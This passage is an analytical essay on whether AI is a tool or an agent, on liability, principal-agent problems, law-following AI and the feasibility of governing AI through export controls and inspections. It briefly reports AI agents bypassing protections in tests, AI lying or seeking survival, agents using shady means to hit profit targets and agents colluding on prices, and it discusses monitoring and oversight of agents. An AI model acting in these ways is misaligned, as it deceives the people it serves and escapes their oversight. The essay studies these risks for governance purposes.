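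Margaryan reaches a similar conclusion by comparing three descriptions of AI: competitor, collaborator and tool. Following the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, Margaryan argues that when people describe AI as a competitor, as Harari does, the agency they seem to hand to machines actually goes to those who design and control the machines. Margaryan also rejects "collaborator", because collaboration requires partners of similar standing who can bear responsibility. Margaryan prefers "tool" because it leaves a person in control, but warns that people can become too dependent on tools and on the logic built into them.

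An article on AIhub describes the same evasion in current practice. When a company blames a failure on its system's "autonomous nature", it draws attention away from the human choices about how to train the system, what permissions to give it and whether to deploy it.

The moral argument proves little about what AI is, because calling a system an agent could help companies escape blame and still be accurate. One party's agency also doesn't generally excuse another party. Employers are responsible for many of the wrongs their employees commit at work, even though employees are agents in every sense of the word. Calling AI a tool can also help companies escape blame. A company that sells an AI agent can say that it only supplied an instrument and that the customer misused it, and Bryson's rule that the operator is ordinarily at fault would help it make that case. The moral argument is best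 read as a demand that no description of AI, including "tool", should let the responsible people escape blame.

### Whether tools are neutral

The excuse that a company merely supplied a tool depends on tools being neutral, which philosophers disputed long before chatbots existed. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner wrote that the planner Robert Moses built the bridges over Long Island's parkways too low for buses in order to keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from the beaches. If so, the bridges kept excluding people regardless of what later drivers intended. Historians have disputed the story, partly because the parkways barred buses anyway.

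The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended the view that technology is value-neutral. He argued that only people have values, so someone who inspected a bridge or its blueprint would find no values in it and would have to study Moses himself to learn what he wanted.

Pitt and Winner disagree about where the politics lies, but on either view a low bridge stops a bus even when every driver means well, so anyone who wants the bus to get through has to change the bridge. Language models have comparable features. Farrell and colleagues note that models tend to be most accurate about situations common in their training data and least accurate about rare ones. A well-meaning employer or doctor could therefore get worse answers about people from a small minority, and no rule about users' intentions would correct that.

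Michael Sacasas, in *Your AI Is Not a Tool* (2026), rejects the word "tool" without calling AI an agent. A person can pick up a tool and put it down, whereas AI, Sacasas writes, "is an environment, and you are in it". Sacasas argues that AI changes how people judge and perceive even when they use it carefully. The evidence is thin, and includes a report from a reader at a company of 600,000 people that the most careful teams are losing the ability to tell a good option from a safe one. Sacasas has a stronger argument when quoting the writer Antón Barba-Kay on Pope Leo's encyclical about AI. The Pope says technology isn't neutral because it takes on the character of those who design, finance, regulate and use it. Barba-Kay answers that this is exactly what people mean when they call technology neutral, namely that everything depends on how people handle it.

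Calling AI neutral also removes it from political scrutiny, an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review argues, because moral choices start to look like technical ones. The tool view doesn't depend on neutrality, though. Someone can believe that AI is a tool and also that its makers built their priorities into it, which is a reason to regulate the makers as well as the users.

### No new rules, or strict ones

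People who agree that AI is a tool draw opposite conclusions about the law. One group argues that AI needs no rules of its own, because a tool does only what people do with it and the law already forbids fraud, theft and negligence whatever tool someone uses. The popular version is that technology is just a tool and what matters is how we use it. Desai and Riedl hold a more careful version, in which they expect existing arrangements to be mostly sufficient.

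The other group reasons that if a tool did the damage, somebody built it, sold it or left it running. Newport calls it "spectacularly negligent" to give hacking software to an unsupervised loop for days, and wants the companies held responsible. Bryson's keynote abstract, *The Limits of Artificial Agency* (2026), describes experienced builders of such systems who "gape in horror" as ordinary users hand over passwords and credit cards to software that nobody has validated. Bryson also writes approvingly of the European Union's effort to legislate.

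The two groups disagree mostly about how much a user can know and control. A cook can see that a knife is sharp, so a society can leave most knife safety to cooks and the general criminal law. A patient can't tell by looking at a pill whether it is safe, so governments make the manufacturer prove it before selling it. An AI agent is more like the pill, because its user usually can't inspect the model or predict what it will suggest at the fortieth step, while the developer can test it many times and decide what it may connect to. The stricter group has the stronger argument here, at least for agents that can spend money or enter other people's systems.

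British regulators have started by applying existing law to AI agents. In October 2026 the country's data protection regulator, the ICO, asked AI companies about agents that had bypassed protections during tests. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) reports that one of its directors took the tool view, saying that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) reports that the next month the four main digital regulators complained in an open letter that companies launching personal AI agents had not always approached them early or openly. But the ICO also acknowledged that there are technical obstacles to reconciling current methods of training models with data protection law (Neely, 2026). It has raised the law's limits with the government and opened a six-week call for evidence, which will inform a statutory code on AI agents.

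## The case that autonomy and scale make AI different

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Yuval Harari illustrated the view that AI is an agent by comparing it to a knife. A person decides whether to use an ordinary knife to cut salad or to murder someone, but AI, Harari said, is "a knife that can decide by itself" which of the two to do. In the full transcript, Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he adds that this knife can invent new kinds of knives, and that AI can lie and manipulate.

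Harari told the audience there was "zero evidence that AIs can feel anything", and his main question was legal. Many countries treat companies as legal persons, New Zealand does the same for some rivers, and India for certain gods. Until now, human executives or trustees have made decisions on their behalf. An AI system could soon manage a bank account or file a lawsuit without a human making the decisions, and Harari asked whether governments would allow that.

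The view that AI is an agent does not depend on Harari's knife analogy or on his claim that AI agents can acquire "the will to survive". The analogy is easy to attack because "decide" suggests someone choosing between cutting salad and committing murder, whereas an AI agent runs on a prompt loop. The claim about survival is much bigger and needs more evidence than a short speech can give. The agent view requires only that no person selected the particular act the software carried out, and that nobody could have listed the possible acts beforehand. Someone holding an ordinary knife knows what they are about to do with it, but a company that tells an AI agent to cut costs may not learn until the next morning which suppliers the agent has dropped.

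### Agency without a mind

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, made an early version of this argument, before AI agents were common products. They avoid drawing a line between agents and everything else, and name four characteristics that give a system more agency the more it has of them:

- Underspecification: the system can reach a goal without instructions about how to reach it.
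- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- Goal-directedness: it behaves as if someone had designed it to achieve a measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: its decisions build on one another over time, or it makes predictions about the distant future.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type each query, choose the papers and take notes. With a more agentic system, the user provides only the subject and never chooses which papers matter. A factory robot can also run for a long time without an operator, but Chan and colleagues don't count it as an agent because its actions affect only the product it is making.

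Chan and colleagues reject the idea that designers fully control what their systems do. But they say that calling a system agentic does not shift responsibility from people to the system, which answers much of Bryson's and Margaryan's worry about scapegoats. They add that people who rule out machine agency by definition will not notice when they are giving up their own agency. They also state that their paper is not about consciousness.

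A defender of the tool view can reply that dogs and explosives also escape their owners' control, and that the law holds the owners responsible without any theory of agency. This is a good reply on who should pay for harm, but a weaker one on how to prevent it. The rules for storing explosives work because chemists know what explosives do, and it is harder to write such rules for a system designed to work out for itself how to do a job.

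An older objection is now much weaker. In the comments on *AGI isn't just a technology*, a forum post from the early days of chatbots, one reader objected that language models "react to stimuli, then go silent again." That was fair at the time. In a prompt loop, however, a second program supplies the next stimulus, so all that remains of the objection is that a person once switched the loop on.

*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of AI agents, uses the same four characteristics as a loose working description. Only 19.4% of the systems it lists had a formal, public safety policy, and fewer than 10% had published results from outside safety testing. These figures should concern anyone who believes makers are responsible for their tools.

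### Grading a thermostat, a chatbot and a coding agent

If agency comes in degrees, regulators need a way to measure it. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose four scales, each from 0 to 5, and say that a system can score on them without having human-like mental states.

Autonomy is how far the system can act without outside direction. At level 1 it automates a single task, at level 3 it does most tasks but needs a person for the critical decisions, and at level 5 it needs no oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted this scale from the one car engineers use for automated driving. Efficacy combines how much the system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter, from a simulated world up to the physical one. Goal complexity rises from one simple aim to many subgoals that the system must balance and put in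 order. Generality is the range of tasks it can do.

In the table below, the grades for the thermostat and the coding agent come from applying the definitions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded the other three systems, two of which are language models that are now old.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
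| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as a browser | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Coding agent that publishes its own changes and calls a person only when something unusual happens | 4 | 3 or more | 4 | 2 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The efficacy column looks wrong. A thermostat scores higher than a chatbot and the same as a model that can operate a browser, because even a small effect on the physical world scores a 3. Software that moves money between bank accounts is hard to place, because it moves real money without a human intermediary but doesn't move anything physical. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call this measure a rough guide and suggest adding speed, scale and reversibility, which would separate the coding agent from the thermostat.

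An AI agent can have more complex goals than a thermostat, which matters for governance because complex goals make its work harder to check. A thermometer is enough to test a thermostat, but testing an agent with a dozen competing subgoals requires judging the trade-offs it made, which may be as hard as doing the job. Generality also matters, because a regulator for one industry can deal with a machine that does one thing, but a general system may cause trouble in industries its regulator knows nothing about.

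Someone who sees AI as a tool can accept every number in the table. Engineers also rate cranes by how much they can lift, and a high rating doesn't make a crane an actor. The highest-scoring system here is a car, a kind of machine that governments have regulated for a century. The scales therefore don't settle Eliza Mik's question in Jotwell about when a tool becomes an actor. But they make it less urgent, because a law can tie duties to a system's grade without calling the system a tool or an actor. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest periodic review for systems at level 1 of autonomy, and continuous monitoring with a way to override the system at level 4.

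The crane comparison is misleading in one respect. A crane's rating stays the same until someone rebuilds it, but an AI system's grades can change in an afternoon, when a customer connects the same model to a payment account or gives it a memory. A safety assessment of the model alone would miss that change.

### Delegating to software

Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* starts from the principal-agent problem, which economists knew about long before AI. When one person delegates work to another, the second may know more than the first and may want something different. Kolt explores this problem with an instruction that the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman proposed as a test for AI: turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months.

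The user who gives this instruction faces hidden information. They can't easily tell beforehand whether a general-purpose assistant can run a shop, or afterwards whether it made its money honestly. The law requires human agents to tell their principals what they know about the job, but researchers can't yet reliably establish what an AI agent "knows" or whether its reports match that knowledge.

The instruction also leaves the system to decide which platform to use, which customers to pursue and what to claim in the adverts. Because shady conduct is harder to measure than profit, a system that optimises for what it can measure may resort to such conduct to make the profit.

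Loyalty is a problem even though the software has no interests of its own, because the company that built it does. An agent might pass on a user's confidential information for use in personalised marketing or in training new models. Kolt also imagines a customer's AI agent haggling over a price with a seller's AI agent when the same company built and runs both.

Finally, an AI agent may delegate work to other agents. AutoGPT, an early example, could create agents to help it. A human agent can normally appoint a subagent only in an emergency or with good reason to believe the principal consents. Nobody has settled whether a program's subagents should report to the program or to the person who started it.

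Principals have three main remedies with human agents, and Kolt argues that all of them fit AI agents badly. Incentives rely on self-interest. A chief executive who owns shares gains when the shareholders do, but an AI agent has no use for shares. Developers might be able to make an agent care about its own money, but Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the very conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. AI agents also often fail through incompetence, and a bonus would not help a customer-service program that misstates the refund policy in an unfamiliar case.

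Monitoring is hard because AI agents work very fast and may do things no supervisor thought to look for. Three law professors whom Kolt quotes also point out that it is odd to ask people to check a system designed to outperform them. Because a program does not fear penalties, the only sanction left is to dismiss the agent, which may be expensive if the business has come to depend on it.

Mik objects mainly to the vocabulary. "Agent" means one thing in law and another in computing, and Mik asks whether people should speak of conflicts of interest at all when the fault may be "sloppy prompts, or simply bad programming". Kolt says the article uses agency law as a lens and does not apply it to software. The objection still has force, because the wrong word can suggest the wrong remedy, such as a lawsuit for disloyalty when a badly written objective needs repair. But changing the words does not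 solve the problems, since the user is no better off if a "disloyal" system is instead called "built to serve its maker".

Supporters of the tool view have a better reply to the argument about remedies. Nobody needs to bribe or threaten a machine they can change. Software can also keep a complete record of its actions, which few employees would tolerate, and Kolt agrees that in this respect AI agents may be easier to watch than people. But the developer is usually the one who can change the machine, and the user who needs it changed usually can't retrain the model and may not understand the record. So part of the principal-agent problem moves to the relationship between a customer and a company. This is a relationship between people, as they maintain, but the company knows far more than the customer, as Kolt says.

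### Five hundred reviewers

None of this depends on how many agents there are. Scale creates a separate difficulty, which simple arithmetic shows.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a company runs 1,000 AI agents, that each takes 60 actions an hour, and that a person needs 30 seconds to check one action. The number of people needed to check everything is

reviewers = agents × actions per hour × seconds per check ÷ 3,600

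which comes to 1,000 × 60 × 30 ÷ 3,600 = 500. The company would have to employ one person for every two agents, and these people could never take a break. Most of the savings that made the agents attractive would be gone, so the company would be under pressure to check less, or to check faster than anyone can read.

People who see AI as a tool reply that nobody inspects every movement of a factory machine either, and that people check what matters. If only one action in a hundred spends money, deletes a file or contacts an outsider, and the software holds just those actions for approval, then five reviewers are enough. This is sensible, and it shows that supervision at scale is possible, but it depends on somebody knowing in advance which actions matter.

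*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an act may be harmless when a person does it but harmful at the speed or scale of AI. For example, 60,000 requests in an hour may knock a small shop's website offline, even though a reviewer would rightly approve any one of them. The article gives the example of financial markets, where large numbers of sophisticated agents could learn to get around safeguards that regulators designed to stop manipulation by people and companies. Preventing this kind of harm requires limiting the total number of actions, with a cap on the rate or an automatic halt. Stock exchanges already use automatic halts, and they didn't need to settle whether a trading program is an agent to adopt them.

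Another way to reduce the number of reviewers is to have AI systems check other AI systems, which Kolt calls promising but potentially perilous. Such a checker is fast enough, but it can fail in the same ways as the systems it checks, and people may watch less carefully because it is there. If the checker runs on the same model as the agents, it may be unable to detect some of their mistakes.

### One flaw in every copy

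That last risk is correlated failure, in which many systems go wrong together because they share a flaw. Kolt quotes the observation that the salient difference between human and machine agents is "scalability and replicability." A developer trains a system once and can then copy it without limit.

If 1,000 employees each have a 1% chance of misreading a new instruction, independently of one another, about ten will get it wrong, and the chance that all of them will is practically zero. If the same instruction goes to 1,000 copies of one program, which has a 1% chance of misreading it and always responds in the same way, the expected number of errors is still ten. But there is now a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance of 1,000. If the instruction is about approving loans, a bank that could absorb ten bad loans a day might not survive 1,000.

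Real cases fall between completely shared and completely independent failures. Copies of a model don't all respond alike, because they receive different prompts and their output is partly random. Employees can also make the same mistake if they all learn it from the same bad manual. The degree to which copies fail together has to be measured for each system.

Defenders of the tool view can say that mass-produced goods have always failed this way. A badly designed brake is in every car of that model, and a recall can fix it. A software developer can also correct every copy it still controls in one update, whereas no employer can correct 1,000 people overnight. This seems right, and it makes correlated failure more a reason for strict product rules than a reason to stop calling AI a product. The remaining worry is how much damage the copies can do before anyone notices. At the rate in the earlier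 illustration, 1,000 agents would take 60,000 actions in the first hour.

AI agents, unlike brakes, may also respond to one another. Kolt describes how a failure in one agent could spread to others that rely on it, and how the agents of competing shops might learn to keep prices high together. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, whom Kolt quotes, compares abandoned agents to space junk. If nobody knows who launched them or how to turn them off, one collision may set off a chain of others. Recalling one product would not stop such a chain, because each company's software might be working as its makers intended.

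### Software that obeys the law

The argument from norms and penalties assumes that software can't understand a norm and doesn't fear a penalty. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) reject the first assumption and try to make the second irrelevant. They propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents and, at least where the stakes are high, require developers and users to make sure that their agents refuse illegal orders and don't use illegal means to carry out legal ones. Their main concern is future agents that could do anything a human expert can do at a computer.

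Earlier writers on this idea mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code, which works poorly for words like "reasonable". O'Keefe and colleagues argue that language models have removed this obstacle, because they can process a statute in ordinary English and apply it to a case with some reliability. Fear of punishment then matters less, because lawmakers can require a machine to be designed a certain way, which they can't do with people. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig called this kind of control "architecture", and the standard example is the speed bump, which slows drivers whether or not they care about fines.

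O'Keefe and colleagues also use the example of a knife. They agree that one should blame the stabber for a stabbing, but argue that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

A supporter of the tool view might answer that devices similar to such knives already exist. Some table saws stop the blade when it touches a finger, and nobody thinks the saw has legal duties. But the saw only has to detect contact with skin, while the knife would have to tell a murder from an operation, which takes something like a judgment about the law. O'Keefe and colleagues call an entity a "legal actor" if it can reason about its duties and adjust its behaviour, even if it has no rights and is not a legal person. They point out that the law already separates rights from duties, for example by protecting small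 children while imposing few duties on them. They also admit that the clearest past case of duties without rights is slavery, which they reject as a model.

Many offences require a state of mind such as intent, and people disagree about whether software has any. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways around this problem. Courts could infer a state of mind from outward evidence, as they do with people. For instance, they could treat an AI agent as knowing whatever was in its prompt. They could also consult the reasoning text that many models generate before an answer, though this text may not reflect how the model reached that answer. Or lawmakers could define a parallel offence that doesn't require a state of mind. The public mainly needs AI agents not to obtain other people's property by making false statements, and a court can check whether a statement was false without deciding whether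 the program intended to deceive.

The strongest reason for the proposal is the risk that governments will use AI agents to carry out unlawful orders. A human official can refuse such an order, and may fear prosecution for obeying it. Agency law also leaves human agents with their own duty to obey the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical assessment of the proposal, quotes its explanation that principals could otherwise profit from harms their agents did for them. An AI agent that simply does what it is told has no such duty and does not fear prosecution. O'Keefe and colleagues call these agents "AI henchmen" and warn that a government staffed by them would be far more prone to tyranny. Suing the government afterwards is a weak safeguard, because legal immunities often protect the state and its officials.

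The tool view's best reply is that this is a product standard like the one for brakes, since people would still have to build the agent to comply. That is largely true, but the standard would be very unusual. A brake standard specifies a stopping distance, whereas this one would require the machine to work out what a large part of the law requires in each case.

That makes reliability the main practical problem. A language model can be in good working order and still produce an illegal plan. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) recalls the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's remark that machines in good working order are "embodiments of law". The remark fits a thermostat, which can break down but can't disobey. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, which refused between 85% and 99% of the requests it should have refused, depending on the test, and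 complied with only 71% to 85% of those it should have accepted. Newer models may do better, but with thousands of agents even a 1% failure rate would produce many violations.

Another objection is that developers should concentrate on human preferences instead of law. A commenter on *Law-Following AI 1*, an early online statement of the idea, argued that a system that follows those preferences will obey any obviously good law anyway. But people disagree about what is good. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, reply that democratically enacted laws have a legitimacy that a company's choice of values lacks, and that courts can settle disputes about what a law means.

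The workshop brought more than forty scholars to Cambridge in August 2025, and much of the discussion was critical. People dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits, and software that never bent a rule might apply old or minor ones more harshly than legislators intended. Developers would also have to decide whether an agent should follow the letter of a statute or its purpose, a question on which judges disagree. Some participants thought ordinary liability would give private companies enough reason to keep their agents within the law. Others doubted it, noting that cyber insurance seems to have done little to improve security. Few disputed that the threat of liability would restrain a government's AI agents less than it restrains human officials.

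## The case that AI cannot be governed, and the replies

The feasibility objection is that nobody can enforce rules on AI, which would make every rule proposed so far useless, including spending limits on purchasing agents and duties to refuse illegal orders. The reasons people give for it support different conclusions. Some suggest that AI can't be stopped, meaning that no authority can keep people from building or running it. That would still leave room to shape AI by influencing who builds it, how carefully and how fast. No government has stopped drunk driving, for example, but breath tests and licence bans have made it rarer. AI would be ungovernable only if nobody could shape it. Other reasons show only that governing AI takes money or means giving up some benefits or freedom.

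In *Regulating AI Development*, Steven Koonin (2026) limits the objection to rules on the development of more capable models, which he describes as a worldwide activity that no single country can restrain. He accepts that countries can regulate how people use AI within their borders, in hiring, lending or medicine, and says that they already do. In his view, talk of "regulating AI" as one project makes rules on development look more feasible than they are. It can also lead people who hear that no treaty could stop the next model to conclude, wrongly, that courts can't stop a bank from using a biased one.

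Many of the harms people suffer now come from how AI is used. In *Can AI Be Governed?*, Onur Bakiner (2026) lists false statements by chatbots, disinformation, mass surveillance and psychological harm among the problems that affect people every day, and doubts that frontier models are the most pressing risk. Even if Koonin is right on every point, governments could still deal with many of these problems.

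### AI changes faster than the law

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy depends on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission from the early days of motoring, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

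Arms control illustrates both halves of the dilemma. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, note that before the First World War, European powers banned only poison gas released from projectiles. Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres, which the treaty technically allowed. A 1907 convention protected only "undefended" cities from bombing because its drafters didn't foresee how little any city's defences would do against bombers. Lamberth and Scharre also warn of the later half of the dilemma, that military AI may be harder to regulate once armed forces have built it into their operations.

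AI may leave less time between the two halves than cars or gas did. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. He writes that in four years, models have gone from barely managing one sensible line of code to writing most of the software at the leading AI companies. His later essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) adds that progress has sped up drastically since the summer of 2026, mainly because companies use AI to build the next generation of AI, which engineers call recursive self-improvement. If this continues, a law that takes three years to pass will be more out of date when it takes effect than the same law would have been in 2020.

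But the dilemma describes a trade-off between knowledge and leverage, and people can still act when that trade-off is unfavourable. Cars were thoroughly entrenched when governments required seat belts and took the lead out of petrol. They acted late, and many people died in the meantime, but they did change the cars. Collingridge himself advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could correct later, and didn't conclude that control was hopeless.

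Drafters can also avoid some of the guesswork. Lamberth and Scharre point to the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which has held so far. It covers any laser weapon "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, so engineers can't escape it by changing the weapon's power or construction.

For AI, the early half of the dilemma may already be over. Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones, just as experiments on bacteria would reveal little about human psychology. He thinks current models are a "gold mine" of evidence, so an extra year or two would now be worth having. Amodei has an interest in this conclusion, since his company spent those years building the models. Still, if he is right, regulators now know a good deal and haven't yet lost all their leverage.

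Governments can also act very fast. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary framework for sharing frontier models with the government, and Just Security points out that the administration couldn't lawfully have made licences compulsory without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. But before officials had put the order into practice, they went much further by using export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies may go to foreigners, without waiting for Congress. According to Michael Aaron Cody's *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), Anthropic received a letter on June 12, issued under the commerce secretary, that told it to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone.

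The government was unprepared. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration quoted by PYMNTS, said officials had done no preparatory work and hired none of the necessary experts, and he called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that two weeks after the letter, OpenAI confirmed that under government pressure it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations that federal officials had vetted. In early August the administration reportedly finished its framework but kept it secret. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covered.

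The speed of AI therefore makes governance more prone to mistakes, but not impossible. A government that waits until it understands a model may act too late, and one that acts at once may cut off the wrong people for reasons it can't explain. Hiring experts and writing procedures before the next emergency would reduce both risks, and neither requires Congress to keep pace with the models.

### Nobody can recall a copied file

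Koonin next argues that a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, which anyone who has it can copy in seconds and send around the world. Researchers have also published the main methods for making such files. He writes that a determined person needs no secret factory, because "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice."

The argument that AI can't be stopped is strongest, and correct, for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company can turn off a model on its own servers, but it can't retrieve copies from other people's computers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control once they publish the weights. A government could ban possession of a published model, and law-abiding companies would delete it, but the people the government most wanted to stop would probably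 keep their copies.

The June letter tested the opposite case. Anthropic had kept the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 private, so one company's decision was enough to take the models away from every user. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, on July 1, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Cody believes the reversal showed how hard it was to sustain the restriction while people could get comparable capabilities elsewhere. But the government also obtained safeguards that Anthropic hadn't offered before, which is a way of shaping AI. Both readings can be right, since the rival products would have given officials a good reason to settle for safeguards.

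The shutdown hurt people who weren't its target. Michael Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, notes that in theory US citizens could still use the models. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns American developers that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend their flagship products with little notice. Stratfor says such limits could slow American companies and help Chinese ones sell competing models.

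People who think the spread of AI can be managed usually point out that a model file is useless without a computer to run it. Training or running a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which very few companies can supply. Nvidia dominates the design of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture. TSMC in turn relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Khawam thinks export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

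AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons to doubt that chip export controls can permanently stop other countries from catching up in AI. Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, Chinese companies may eventually learn to make equivalents, and better algorithms can do more with fewer chips. The article concludes that the controls can only delay other countries, and that the real policy question is how to use that time.

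That period may be short. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) posted for discussion on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If a Chinese developer then publishes the weights of a model that has caught up, keeping the American model's weights private will have delayed the spread of its abilities by about a year at most. A year is long enough to repair a lot of vulnerable software, but only if somebody uses the time to do it. Governments can thus influence when a capability spreads and who has it first, even though they can't withdraw it once it has spread.

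### Compliance is hard to check

Koonin doubts that anyone could tell whether the major governments had kept a promise to limit the training of new models, and explains why by comparing AI with nuclear weapons.

A nuclear weapons programme needs uranium or plutonium, enrichment plants and reactors. Satellites can photograph the plants, seismometers can pick up tests, and air samples can contain traces of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, therefore has buildings to visit and materials to count. Biological weapons are harder to detect because a good laboratory may be enough to make them, but they still leave some clues. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer wants part of a dangerous germ, and a country that planned an attack might first vaccinate its own population. Koonin argues that AI is the hardest of the three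 to detect, because a data center training a dangerous model looks just like one forecasting the weather from outside.

The AI Frontiers article on nonproliferation adds that AI has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology, and that a model's strategic value depends on how well it performs, whereas even an old, crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position. These are good reasons not to copy the IAEA, but they don't show that AI is ungovernable. The article itself recommends other models for governing it, including the US Food and Drug Administration and the international body that sets standards for civil aviation. Koonin, who also rejects the nuclear analogy, rejects the comparison with the FDA too, because that agency approves separate products whose chemistry it can test.

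The difference in strategic value may make agreements easier. If a slightly better model brings only a slight advantage, a country that suspects its rival of minor cheating has less reason to abandon the agreement. This would not hold if a future system gave its owner a permanent lead, a possibility the article describes as unproven.

Koonin's main example also doesn't match his subject, the frontier of AI. He describes training a model with 70 billion parameters on rented computers, which nobody could distinguish from ordinary work, but that is a modest size for a language model. The largest data centers are hard to hide, even though outside observers can't see what the chips are computing.

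AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes to find that out through "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China would each admit the other's inspectors to their leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around the offices and data centers, question staff, and read but not change internal messages, code, work logs and records of computer use. Companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes. Inspectors could then check which jobs were using the most computing power, or limit how long AI agents did research without supervision. To find hidden projects, they would compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips each country had declared, and also check satellite images and electricity consumption.

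Inspection faces a political difficulty that Lamberth and Scharre describe for arms control generally. An inspector who can see enough to confirm that a country is obeying an agreement may also see weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. According to the inspection proposal, spies, hackers and departing employees already carry secrets out of AI companies, so inspection would give away little more. That may be true, but it won't persuade a government that believes its secrets are safe.

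Software is a second difficulty because a country could update it after the inspectors left. Lamberth and Scharre suggest devices that monitor the software continuously, but they warn that an innocent update just before a conflict might set off an alarm and look like a violation. Permanent inspectors would have a better chance of telling the difference. AI Frontiers cites the American and Russian officers who counted each other's warheads by hand as a precedent, but AI inspectors would face harder judgments, because warheads are easy to recognise and even a model's own engineers may not know whether a training run will make it safer or merely more capable.

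Sometimes negotiators can avoid such judgments by regulating a feature that everyone can see. Several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile because inspectors couldn't easily tell which missiles carried nuclear warheads. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that countries worried about swarms of intelligent drones could similarly ban all small armed drones, however simple their software.

A small trial of inspection has begun at Anthropic. In September 2026 Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had started working with them by November. An evaluator a company invites is much easier to accept than an official from a rival power, and Anthropic can presumably withdraw the invitation.

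Checking compliance looks possible, though intrusive and politically difficult, for the few companies that have enough chips to train frontier models. Koonin's argument is much more convincing for small models. A treaty that tried to control everything a person can train on rented computers would be nearly unenforceable, and letting inspectors try to enforce it would greatly reduce people's privacy.

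### No one will stop first

Inspectors are useful only if there is an agreement to inspect, and Koonin doubts that countries would keep one. He thinks governments honour international commitments while they are cheap and break them when they become expensive, as with the climate agreements. An AI agreement would be harder to keep, because a country that held back would give up military strength as well as money. Outsiders could see whether a democracy was complying, but a secretive authoritarian state could in effect choose whether to comply, so the agreement would mainly restrain democracies, the countries Koonin worries about least.

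Koonin also thinks voters would tire of restraint. Giving up nuclear weapons deprived most people of nothing they wanted, whereas limits on AI development might deprive them of better cancer tests, new drugs and higher crop yields. He says public anger about AI in the United States is overwhelmingly about how companies use it, rather than whether the country should lead in developing it. But in a Quinnipiac poll, 86% of adults favoured independent safety standards that might slow development.

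In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, former White House adviser Ben Rhodes (2026) calls the powerlessness that AI executives and the government profess "an illusion." The executives say that only the government can slow them down, the government says that the market sets the pace, and both say that China leaves them no choice. Rhodes replies that a government could, among other measures, require standard safety tests before release, reports of worrying incidents, and human control, and could ban some uses outright. If governments refuse, he wants the companies to agree among themselves to pause or slow down significantly.

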